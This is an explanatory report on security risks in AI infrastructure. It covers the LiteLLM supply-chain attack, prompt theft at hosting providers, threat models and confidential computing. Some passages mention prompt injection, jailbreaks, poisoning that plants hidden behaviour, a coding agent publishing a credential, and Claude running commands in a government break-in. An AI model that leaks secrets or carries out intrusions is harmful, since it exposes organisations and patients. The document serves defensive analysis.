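Many people use AI through small apps on public platforms, where a developer uploads a model with a web page and the platform provides the machines. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) examined 972,546 such apps on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope in *Your Space is My Zone*. They found that 139,475 of them, or 14%, used a version of Gradio with at least one known flaw that allows remote code execution. They counted apps by version number alone, and some may not use the faulty part of Gradio, so the figure shows how many apps run an outdated version, not how many an attacker could take over.

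The researchers searched for mistakes in the apps' own code with an automatic analysis, then checked samples of the results by hand. The analysis flagged 1,442 places where a user's input might run as a command, and 83 of the 300 they checked were real. It also flagged 936 apps that might write passwords or keys into their logs, and 94 of the 500 they checked did. If the samples are representative, about 400 of the flagged places and 180 of the flagged apps have these flaws.

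Hugging Face's website showed the button for an app's log only to the app's developer, but its API gave any user the log of any public app. Gu and colleagues found 9,372 apps that logged what their users typed. In 62 of these, the labels of the input fields suggested personal medical data, such as patients' histories and medication. They also found 27 apps with apparent backdoors, some more than a year old. Developers often start a new app by copying an existing one, and at least one backdoor had spread this way.

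The models on these platforms raise a similar problem. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, examined 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged, for example because the file could run code when opened. They found 3,757 of these models named in the code of 5,040 GitHub projects, and 657 named in 1,239 hosted apps. Hugging Face made the most frequently named model for automated tests, so a mention does not prove that anyone is in danger. The second most frequently named, a sentiment classifier, appeared in 449 projects and 82 apps, although the scanner had warned that its file could run code.

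Nguyen and colleagues then looked for patterns in how 1,156 Python files used flagged models. In none of the patterns they found did developers check where a model came from or whether its file had changed. In 261 cases, the developer had left out or switched off a protective setting in the loading function. As with LLaMA-Factory, the danger of leaving it out can depend on the installed version of PyTorch. The old default was suitable only for trusted files, much as running Ollama without a login is suitable only on a trusted network.

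### Do these figures apply to hospitals and courts?

Many of the owners of these servers and apps are probably hobbyists, students or developers trying something out. More than 210,000 of the services that Hou and colleagues found had no proper domain name, which would be unusual for a finished product. Amazon hosts 88,257 of all the services in that study, but this doesn't show who runs them, since both hobbyists and companies rent from Amazon. None of the six studies sampled hospitals or courts, and Gu and colleagues could not examine private apps inside organisations, so the results don't show how many hospital AI servers are open to strangers. The share is probably far below 43%, since hospitals usually keep internal servers behind a firewall.

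The objection is weaker for flaws in the code. A hospital that installs vLLM or Gradio gets the same program, with the same flaws, as a hobbyist. Its firewall reduces the number of people who can exploit them, but a large hospital's network connects thousands of workstations and medical devices. An attacker who takes over one of these may be able to reach an AI server that was never on the public internet and has no login because its operators trusted the internal network.

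The line between hobby projects and serious use is also not very clear. Wichita State University built an app on Hugging Face that used real student data to help students choose a major. Gu and colleagues found the administrator's password in its public source code. Developers have tuned 32 further models from medalpaca-7b, a medical language model on the list of flagged models. These are individual cases and can't show how common such mistakes are in institutions.

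The hospital in the scan example also has to consider the vendor, which runs the inference server and may be a small company with few security staff. Surveys can't show whether that particular server is open, so the hospital would learn more by asking the vendor whether the server requires a login even for requests from inside the vendor's own network.

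## What have real break-ins shown?

Real break-ins show what attackers do once they are inside AI infrastructure, while surveys and decoys only show where it is weak. Three cases from 2026 reveal, at least in part, how the attackers got in, what they reached and took, who noticed, and what would have stopped them.

### From a security scanner to a hiring firm

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers have included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026 it lost data in a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. TechInformed traces the attack back through two open-source programs. One is LiteLLM, the gateway software, which is also a Python library. The other is Trivy, a scanner that developers use to look for security flaws in their own software. The attack went as follows:

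1. On 19 March, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also tampered with ready-made scripts that run Trivy on GitHub.
2. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy as part of their automatic release checks. They think the attack on LiteLLM probably started there. The attackers gained control of a maintainer's account.
3. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public site from which most Python users install libraries.
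4. On machines that ran the malicious code, it searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to the attackers.
5. Intruders got into Mercor's systems, reportedly with a stolen credential for its private network.

The monitoring company Datadog considered version 1.82.8 more dangerous than 1.82.7. In 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the file that runs the gateway. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the theft could begin on a machine that had LiteLLM installed but never used it. An engineer at the scan vendor who had installed this version just to try it could have lost the key to the cloud account by running an unrelated Python program.

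Mercor has confirmed the break-in but not the account of it given by Lapsus$, a gang that steals data and demands money to keep it private. Lapsus$ said it had taken about four terabytes. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) lists what the gang claimed to have, and Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* summarises what Mercor later found.

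| | Mercor's account | Claims and unconfirmed reports |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Malicious versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials | A stolen credential for Tailscale, a private-network service |
| Experts' data | Sensitive data of "only a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | A user database of 211 gigabytes, and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents |
| Other data | Limited effect on customers' data, none on employees' data | 939 gigabytes of source code |

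Lapsus$ gains from making the theft look large, while Mercor, which faces several lawsuits over the breach, gains from making it look small. The gang published samples, including what appeared to be internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, so it probably had at least some of the data. Even a very limited subset could include many people, since 1% of five million is 50,000. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security review.

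The number of victims is much less certain than some reports suggest. Mercor told Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, but a victim has reason to present an attack as widespread. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, but the summary is AI-generated and gives no source for either figure. Download counts don't help much either, because LiteLLM's nearly 95 million monthly downloads include repeated downloads by automated processes, and only two versions were malicious. According to Hartman, as of 1 April Mercor was the first organisation to confirm that it was a victim of the campaign. Thousands of others may have installed the malicious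 code without attackers ever using their credentials.

Mercor said its own security team noticed the intrusion. The malicious versions of LiteLLM disappeared within hours of their discovery, but this did not disable the stolen credentials. Hartman summarises an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that the attackers used an automatic tool to check which stolen keys still worked. They were exploring the victim's cloud account within 24 hours of confirming that a key worked, so a company that took a week to replace its keys would probably have been too late.

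LiteLLM users who had installed the project's official container escaped the attack. The container fixes the exact version of every library, so a new release on PyPI has no effect until somebody updates the container. Other users could have protected themselves by fixing versions too. This is less reliable against the first step of the attack, because the Trivy attackers also tampered with release tags. A tag is a name for a version, and anyone with enough access can attach it to different code. A checksum is safer because it is computed from the code and changes when the code does. After the attack, investigators used checksums to compare LiteLLM's releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with its public source code, and found no further tampering.

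### Attacks on exposed gateways

In the second case, the attackers could reach running LiteLLM gateways from outside, so they didn't need to plant anything in LiteLLM itself. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), published by Microsoft in August, describes attacks on exposed AI servers, including these gateways. The attackers collected credentials, set up ways to stay on the machines, and mined cryptocurrency.

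An attacker who steals credentials from a single gateway can get into accounts at several AI companies. Attackers can also use a victim's hardware and electricity to mine cryptocurrency for themselves. This is theft, and it may also slow the AI service down, which would make it a mild attack on availability.

An attacker could stay on a machine by, for example, adding a hidden user account or a task that starts their program again after every restart. An operator who only installs the missing update closes the original way in but leaves the new one open, and the stolen keys still work. The safer response is to rebuild the machine and replace every key it held.

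Microsoft's observations are consistent with the credential-stealing code that Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy received in the preceding months, and they also show what attackers do on real servers. Keeping the gateways off the public internet would have stopped strangers from reaching them. Where a gateway has to be public, prompt updates and a login for every function would make an attack harder.

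### Planted secrets in two million prompts

People who send prompts to an AI hosting company can rarely see who reads them. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes a test of this by Dragos, a security company that mainly protects industrial systems. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and a set of credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud. The researchers then waited for somebody to use the links or credentials.

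Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, a single use was enough to trace the leak. Suppose Dragos puts key A in a prompt to one hosting company and key B in a prompt to another, and records which key went where. The keys are too long to guess and appear nowhere else. If a stranger later tries to log in with key B, it must have come from the prompt to the second company, unless Dragos's own records have leaked. If both prompts contained the same key, Dragos would learn only that at least one of the companies had leaked it.

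The method identifies which prompt somebody copied but not where they copied it, and a prompt may pass through several companies. A login with a planted key is stronger evidence than a visit to a planted link, because some security software opens links automatically. The experiment can't detect a thief who copies prompts but never uses anything in them, so it can only give a minimum number of break-ins.

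Dragos found break-ins at three AI providers by planting secrets in the prompts it sent them, as The Hacker News describes in *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The earliest began in mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest, a thief copied every prompt Dragos sent to one company during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys. The company had rejected some of these prompts before any model processed them, so the thief was apparently copying traffic where it first arrived. In some cases the thief tested keys within hours, then searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to add new users. One attacker seems to have been inside two of the companies at once, since secrets from both turned up on the same rented server. According to Constantin's *Dragos planted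 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026), the companies were also handling real customers' prompts, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

Dragos did not name the three companies, but Together AI, a large hosting company, is probably one of them. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) notifies customers that prompts from June and July leaked, and Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) describes how. For testing, Together AI had saved samples of customers' prompts in a private store on Hugging Face. An AI coding agent then put a credential for this store into code on the company's public GitHub page. An automatic scan found the credential and the company withdrew the code, but somebody had already copied the credential and downloaded the samples. That person searched the samples for more credentials and tested them,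 including five that belonged to Dragos.

Other hosting companies had different weak points. Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) reports that the intruder at Phala came in through a monitoring dashboard. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a break-in that month through a flaw in its inference server.

Some of the stolen prompts carried a "zero data retention" setting, which should mean that the hosting company does not routinely store a prompt after answering it. Moore noted that such a setting doesn't help once an attacker is inside the system. It is only a promise about storage, so it cannot stop the attacker from copying prompts as they arrive.

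Dragos also found people reading prompts without any break-in. On one marketplace, customers' requests go to whichever seller offers the lowest price, and some sellers logged what passed through. One seller, working from a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. The same person tested several planted Amazon keys, one of which had passed through another company's gateway. That company had been forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers.

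Systems at a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models, and in about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. They also opened links in prompts sent to American companies that resell the lab's models, so those prompts were evidently reaching the lab.

Automatic security monitoring could be an innocent explanation for many of the visits that Dragos recorded, though not for all of them. According to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the Chinese AI company MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them and opened some. These included links from zero-retention requests. MiniMax said it had since switched this off on the routes it had confirmed, and had found no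 sign that prompts had reached third parties. In one case that monitoring would not explain, somebody posted a planted link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos did not name the company involved.

OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many hosting companies, responded within days. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three hosting companies, notified all potentially affected customers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one hosting company's entry point for one model. OpenRouter is also adapting Dragos's method for continuous testing and checking whether hosting companies forward prompts to others. It wants evidence from the companies before it restores any labels. It said the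 findings showed no break-in at OpenRouter itself.

Neither of OpenRouter's figures is a count of break-ins, since it cut some of the 125 endpoints only as a precaution. As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three companies it removed, but Miller, relying on a post on X, names them as AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. If that is right, Together AI was not among them, and they are probably not the same three companies where Dragos found break-ins.

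Since its leak, Together AI has moved to short-lived or narrowly limited credentials and now checks all proposed code changes for secrets. Either change might have prevented the leak. Customers can do less, but they can choose the hosting company themselves, avoid resellers and keep passwords out of prompts. Keeping passwords out of prompts would protect the scan vendor's keys but not its patients' findings, because the drafting assistant needs those to write a report, and the gateway sends them to an outside company in difficult cases.

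### What the cases share

None of these attackers needed a weakness in a model. The closest to an exception is Together AI, where a coding agent published the working credential that the intruder exploited, but human programmers make the same mistake. Even if the models whose prompts leaked had been able to resist every misleading input, the leak would have been just as bad.

Attackers stole credentials in all three cases, taking them from machines with LiteLLM, from exposed gateways and from prompts. In at least two of the cases, they used the credentials to try to gain further access. AI infrastructure is attractive even to thieves with no interest in AI, because a gateway holds many keys in one place and people paste keys into prompts when they ask a model for help with code.

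The standard advice to install updates quickly is probably good for anyone with an exposed gateway, but the malicious LiteLLM releases reached the people who installed new versions soonest. A reasonable compromise is to install security fixes at once and wait a few days before installing other releases, since other users or security companies often find malicious code quickly. This is imperfect because attackers can describe a malicious release as a security fix.

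### Who reports break-ins, and which ones get noticed

Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell security, which have a reason to look for dramatic cases and describe them dramatically. Dragos and Wiz both benefit if AI companies worry more about break-ins, and Microsoft labels its article on gateways a "success story" for detection and protection, in connection with its security product Defender. This bias matters less for basic facts that the victims have confirmed. Mercor and Together AI each admitted an intrusion that they presumably would rather not have announced, and OpenRouter dropped three of its own suppliers. There is less confirmation of this kind for the gateway attacks, although the decoy provides some. Victims have a reason to understate their losses, so the true size of a loss probably lies between the two accounts.

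The other bias is in which attacks people notice. All three cases mainly involved losses of confidentiality, and nobody reported altered weights, system prompts or answers. This is probably partly because theft really is more common. The attackers in the first two cases apparently wanted money, and they can use or sell a stolen key. Moving a patient down a hospital's queue of scans earns nothing unless the attacker can also demand a ransom.

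But manipulation is also harder to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers steal data from 100 AI systems and quietly alter the behaviour of another 100. If the victims notice half of the thefts and one in twenty of the alterations, they will find 50 thefts and 5 alterations. The chance that three cases picked at random from those 55 are all thefts is roughly

(50/55)^3 ≈ 0.75

Even if theft and manipulation were equally common, it would be unsurprising for all three cases to be thefts. The cases are also not a random sample, so they are even weaker evidence that manipulation is rare.

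Dragos's experiment has the same limitation. A planted key can reveal that somebody has read a prompt, but not that somebody has changed the answer. To detect a changed answer, a customer has to know the right one in advance. The hospital could, for example, send the scan service a few old scans with known results every day. This would catch an attacker who replaced the model with a much worse one, but probably not an attacker who altered the results only for scans from one make of scanner.

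## How much of the risk lies outside the model?

Known break-ins aren't enough to determine how much of an AI system's risk comes from its infrastructure, partly because victims notice theft more easily than manipulation. Security specialists therefore also list the ways an attacker could harm a particular system and estimate how likely each one is. The resulting threat model describes the assets worth protecting, who might attack them, what access each attacker starts with, and the attack paths, or sequences of steps from that access to a harmful result.

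### Assets and access

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) sets out such a model for companies that use machine learning in their daily operations, with the platforms of Uber and Google as references. It lists 15 assets, only one of which is the trained model. The others include the main data store, the programs that check and label data, the training program, the store of finished models and the program that serves predictions. An attacker can therefore change a model's behaviour from many places besides the model file. Some assets matter far more than others, though, so the share of assets outside the model doesn't measure the share of risk.

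Bitton and colleagues also distinguish 11 kinds of access. Some attackers can reach the whole pipeline, while others can only send inputs and see the final answer, or change what a sensor records, for example by placing an object in front of a camera. The scan vendor's drafting assistant gives a little access to anyone who writes a referral letter, because its text may reach the model. An engineer with a login to the vendor's cloud account has much more access.

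Eight experts then compared the kinds of access in pairs. They judged access to the deployed model file the hardest to get, and they rated poisoning attacks fairly low in severity because the attacker needs write access to the training data. The experts largely agreed with each other (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1), but their ratings were opinions rather than measurements. If one cloud credential gives access to both the training data and the finished models, neither may be hard to reach.

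### Who might attack

Opportunists look for any open system, no matter whose it is. Lee cites decoys run by Pillar Security, which recorded about 972 attack sessions a day over 40 days against exposed language-model servers. The people behind the attacks first used a credential within about nine minutes. They sold the access they gained on an online marketplace, so they were also criminals attacking for money. A criminal who reached the scan vendor could sell its keys or threaten to publish its patients' reports.

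Insiders already have access, so an engineer who holds a grudge or has taken a bribe can copy the weights without exploiting any flaw. Competitors want the weights or a close substitute, which they may get by posing as customers, as companies did when they collected Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts.

States have more money and patience than other attackers. A state might want the medical records of a particular official, or to be able to stop hospitals from working during a conflict. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises a lecture by Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The agency managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believes about three quarters had links to states. The share is probably much lower for attacks on ordinary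 companies, few of which would reach a national agency.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) sorts attackers by position rather than identity. An attacker may be able to influence a supplier, send requests to the service like any customer, or work inside the organisation with permission to handle its data. Position is often more useful to a defender, because a criminal and a spy who have both compromised the same library can take the same next steps. Identity still matters for estimating how likely an attack is and what its purpose would be.

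### Putting ordinary and AI-specific steps on one path

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, names the steps of attacks on AI systems. It sorts them into tactics (an attacker's immediate aims) and techniques (ways of achieving those aims), and links techniques to possible defences. Because it covers suppliers as well as models, an analyst can describe a compromised library and a poisoned training set in the same vocabulary. Huang and colleagues point out that ATLAS is not a method of assessment. The scan vendor can use it to learn that a technique exists, but not whether the vendor's own system is vulnerable to it.

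An attack graph shows how the steps of an attack on a particular system connect. Its nodes are facts, such as "the attacker can run commands on the web server", and its rules define which facts make another fact true. A fact may require several conditions at once (AND) or any one of several alternatives (OR).

Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, an open-source program that builds these graphs from network scans and lists of known flaws. The original MulVAL treated training data like any other file, so it had no way to represent that changing the data on one machine would later change a model on another. The extension adds such connections. The researchers demonstrated it on an invented company with a public website and a public prediction service. Both can query a database of training data behind a second firewall, and the company retrains its model every hour. The attacker wants the model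 to give a wrong answer, and the program found two paths:

1. The attacker poses as a customer and sends the prediction service altered inputs until one gets the wrong answer. This path needs no ordinary software flaw.
2. The attacker takes over the web server through a flaw that allows remote code execution, and from there reaches the database. A second flaw, SQL injection, lets them alter the training data. They then wait for the next retraining.

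The risk of a path is the chance that every step succeeds, multiplied by the impact on a scale from 0 to 1:

Customer path: 0.61 × 0.33 ≈ 0.20

Web-server path: 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.10

The web-server path does more damage, but it needs three things to go right for the attacker, so Bitton and colleagues recommend dealing with the customer path first. This ranking is fragile because it depends on the 0.35 chance that the poisoning works, which the researchers rate as low. The paper's formula gives low-performing attacks a chance of 0.71 and high-performing ones 0.35, apparently by mistake, and the worked example swaps the two values. With the formula as printed, both paths would score 0.20.

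The probabilities also come from a three-level scale for rating software flaws, not from counts of real attacks. Huang and colleagues criticise the dependence on experts' weights and don't use probabilities. They instead rate the feasibility of each ATLAS technique from 0 to 3, using evidence such as configuration files and scan reports.

The web-server path also shows why risk is hard to divide between the model and its infrastructure. The path uses two ordinary flaws and one weakness in how the model learns, and repairing any of the three would block it. If each side's share is the risk that repairing it would remove, this path's entire risk counts toward both shares, and the total can exceed 100%.

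### An illustrative calculation

The arithmetic is simpler when an attacker needs only one way in to succeed. Suppose an attacker could seriously harm the drafting assistant in four ways. The yearly chances below are invented for illustration.

| Way in | Example | Chance of success in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the model | A hidden instruction in a referral letter | 10% |
| Serving software | An unpatched flaw in the inference server | 12% |
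| Stolen credentials | An engineer's cloud login | 15% |
| Supplier | A malicious release of a library | 8% |

Adding the chances gives 45%, but this counts some years twice, because two attacks can succeed in the same year. If the four are independent, the chance that none succeeds is the product of the chances that each one fails, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (0.90 × 0.88 × 0.85 × 0.92) ≈ 0.38

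The same formula gives the effect of various improvements:

| Improvement | Chance of at least one successful attack |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| A perfect model, which no input can mislead | 31% |
| Perfect infrastructure | 10% |
| An internal barrier that cuts the supplier route from 8% to 2% | 34% |
| An equally good barrier against stolen credentials, from 15% to 3.75% | 30% |

A perfect model would reduce the yearly risk by about 7 percentage points, and perfect infrastructure would reduce it by about 28. These add up to 35 points rather than the full 38 because in about 3% of years attackers would succeed through both the model and the infrastructure, so fixing only one would not prevent the harm. In this example, between 74% and 82% of the risk lies outside the model, depending on whether those years are included.

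That result depends heavily on the 10% chance of a successful attack through inputs. The other three routes alone still give 31%, so if the chance for inputs were above 31%, improving the model would help more than improving the infrastructure. It might well be that high for an assistant that reads letters from strangers and can order examinations.

The calculation also assumes that attackers don't change their plans. If the vendor protects its credentials, an attacker who would have stolen one may look for a flaw in the inference server instead, in which case the vendor gains less than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues found something similar when they recalculated their ratings for five open-source AI projects as if certain defences were as strong as possible. For the inference server vLLM, the number of techniques in the lowest feasibility band rose from none to nine, but the worst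 rating did not improve because it depended on defences they had left unchanged.

### When the routes share a component

Attack routes are rarely independent in practice. The malicious LiteLLM releases came from a supplier, ran on machines that served models, and stole credentials, so an analyst could count that one attack under three of the four headings.

If the vendor knows how likely each of the four attacks is to succeed in a given year but not how much they overlap, the chance of at least one break-in that year could be from 15% to 45%. It is 15% if the other attacks succeed only in years when somebody also steals a credential, and 45% if no two attacks ever succeed in the same year. More overlap lowers the chance, just as outages with a common cause add less downtime than separate ones.

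Sharing has the opposite effect on barriers. Suppose the vendor runs the supplier's code in a separate account that cannot open patients' reports, and an attacker who has compromised the supplier gets past this barrier one time in four. The chance of a breach by this route falls from 8% to 2%. But if the same supplier also provides the login service for that account, an attacker who controls the supplier may be able to let themselves through. In the worst case, the chance for this route is back at 8% and the total at 38%, even though the vendor has paid for a barrier and believes it works. Multiplying the chances of successive steps, as Bitton and colleagues do, would understate the risk unless the graph includes the login service as a common cause.

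The risk also depends on whether customers share a supplier. Imagine 50 hospitals, each with an 8% yearly chance of a break-in through a supplier. If they use 50 unrelated suppliers, about four hospitals would have a break-in in a typical year. If they all depend on one supplier, most years would have no break-ins, but in 8% of years all 50 hospitals could be hit together. The average number of break-ins is the same, but when all 50 are hit, none can send patients to a neighbour whose systems still work.

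### Do real attackers need AI-specific methods?

Much of the research on misleading inputs relies on gradients. A gradient describes how much a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate it and alter only the pixels that affect the output most. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that attackers outside the laboratory seldom use gradients. They searched a database of AI incidents and found none that involved them.

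Researchers obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, its detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which human experts had to check. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few attempts as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the field.

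Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook detects spam using several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The early layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. A spammer has to get past every layer, so fooling that model alone is not enough.

The phishing evidence has a gap because the researchers examined pages on which the detector was uncertain. A misleading page designed well enough to make the detector confident and wrong would not appear in that sample. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that claim for systems that detect network intrusions, where an outsider normally has neither the model's weights nor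 a way to send test queries. But it cites the earlier work for the lack of real cases, so it adds little new evidence about what attackers do.

Microsoft's experience supports this. Its red team, a group that attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, has tested more than 100 generative AI products. Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025) list as one of their eight main lessons that breaking an AI system doesn't require computing gradients. An earlier talk, Microsoft's *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), stated more bluntly that prompt injection gets the attention while traditional security failures still come first. One of its two examples of such failures was credentials left in the source code of a Copilot product. The other began with the model, when a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions) led to code execution.

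These findings show that attackers prefer easy methods, but not that they avoid attacking the model. A phishing page that gets past a detector with a twenty-year-old trick is still an AI-specific attack, because it made a model misclassify it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker could work without gradients by trying random changes to a file and keeping whichever works best. Prompt injection is even easier, since it requires only the ability to write a sentence.

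*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (June 2023) offers a better argument for the sceptics. It reviews supposedly real attacks on models, taken mainly from ATLAS's own case studies. In some, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it isn't clear who would want to do so maliciously. In others, the attack would not have given a real attacker what they wanted. The paper concludes that organisations can often manage the risk without making the model more robust. The ATLAS case studies are therefore a poor guide to how often criminals attack models. However, the review was published before many organisations had connected language models to email, files and ordering systems, which gives attackers much more to gain.

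The case for the other side doesn't depend on counting incidents, because prompt injection through a referral letter can work even if every server is fully patched. Poisoned training data can also arrive without a break-in. Lee cites a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model, whatever the model's size. For a model with 13 billion weights, this was about 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker could publish such documents on the web and hope that developers collect them. Removing the behaviour later would mean retraining the model. The scan vendor started from somebody else's open model, so it may never learn that the behaviour is there.

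Both sides can be right about different systems. Nearly all of the scan-sorting service's risk depends on infrastructure, since an attacker would usually have to break in even to submit a misleading image. The drafting assistant reads text from outsiders, and the model's share of the risk grows with every permission the hospital gives the assistant.

### Attackers who use AI themselves

Attackers' use of AI is making infrastructure attacks faster and cheaper. In May 2025, the NCSC reported that the time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation had already shrunk to days, and it expected AI to shorten it further. New Zealand's NCSC gives the same warning and tells organisations to plan for attackers who have already got in.

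On 24 November 2026, Britain's cyber agency said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using programs that direct AI agents to look for weaknesses, which were designed for organisations to test their own defences. One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The agents search exhaustively and cost little to run. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, but they can find within minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

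AI also reduces the skill an attacker needs, which makes opportunists harder to distinguish from more capable groups. Lee recounts how one person used two AI products to break into ten Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026, taking about 150 gigabytes of data. Claude executed about three quarters of the remote commands.

The effect on the scan vendor depends on how quickly it installs updates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers publish four serious flaws in its inference server each year, and the vendor installs each fix after seven days. If attackers need five days to turn a published flaw into a working attack, the server is exposed for two days per flaw, or eight days a year. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 24 days a year.

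If the 12% chance in the earlier example comes entirely from these days, tripling them raises it to

1 − 0.88³ ≈ 0.32

The total across all four routes then rises from 38% to 52%, and it would still be 47% with a perfect model. Installing each fix within a day would remove all of this exposure, but it would not help against zero-days, which have no fix yet.

Updating quickly gets harder as the number of updates grows. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026), published on 3 November, Horne said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. AI helps defenders find and repair flaws too, and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation at the time. But attackers can also use each published fix to work out where to look on machines that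 have not installed it.

On 1 December the NCSC shortened its timetable again. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network for hacking tests, although its designers had planted no flaw in it. The agency now advises organisations to install fixes within hours and expose less to the internet. Reducing exposure is probably easier for a small vendor, and it also gives the vendor some time to test an update before installing it.

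The agency's evidence mostly concerns ordinary weaknesses, and the agency believes good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Current tools are also noisy and so easy to detect, although later ones may be stealthier. Attackers could use similar tools to search for prompts that mislead a model. If that became common, attacks through inputs would also become more likely, and the balance of risk between model and infrastructure might change less than these figures suggest.

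## Can an AI system be secure on infrastructure its owner does not trust?

When the scan vendor rents a server, the cloud company's administrators can normally read whatever it is processing. Confidential computing aims to stop them by running software in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator can't read. Engineers call the protected part of the machine an enclave or a trusted execution environment (TEE). It can protect confidentiality and integrity, but not availability, since the operator can switch the machine off.

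The use of enclaves in AI is spreading. WhatsApp runs a model in them to summarise encrypted messages, and Miller notes that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing a similar service.

### Checking a machine before sending it data

Suppose the vendor runs the drafting assistant on a rented server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. Before the hospital's software sends a referral letter, it should get proof of what is running there:

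1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the GPU, and only a small security processor on the chip can use it. The Intel processor has secrets of its own. Certificates from the two makers let anyone recognise signatures from genuine chips.
2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a fresh key that the host's operating system and administrators never have. It also computes a checksum of the software it loads, known as the measurement.
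3. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and agrees on session keys with the virtual machine. The two then encrypt everything they send each other, because the host could otherwise read or alter it on the way.
4. The hospital's software sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains this number, the measurement and a public key whose private half exists only inside the virtual machine. The GPU signs a report on its own state.
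5. The hospital's software checks both signatures, rejects firmware with known flaws, and compares the measurement with the one it expects from the vendor's published source code.
6. If everything matches, it encrypts the letter with the public key. Only the software inside the virtual machine can decrypt it.

The signed reports, called attestation, show which software the machine loaded, but not whether that software is trustworthy. Somebody still has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the expected measurement.

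The hospital must also trust the chip makers. Most of NVIDIA's design is not public, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to work out much of it by intercepting messages between the software and an H100 GPU. The protection also varies between chip generations. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, while the newer Blackwell generation encrypts both.

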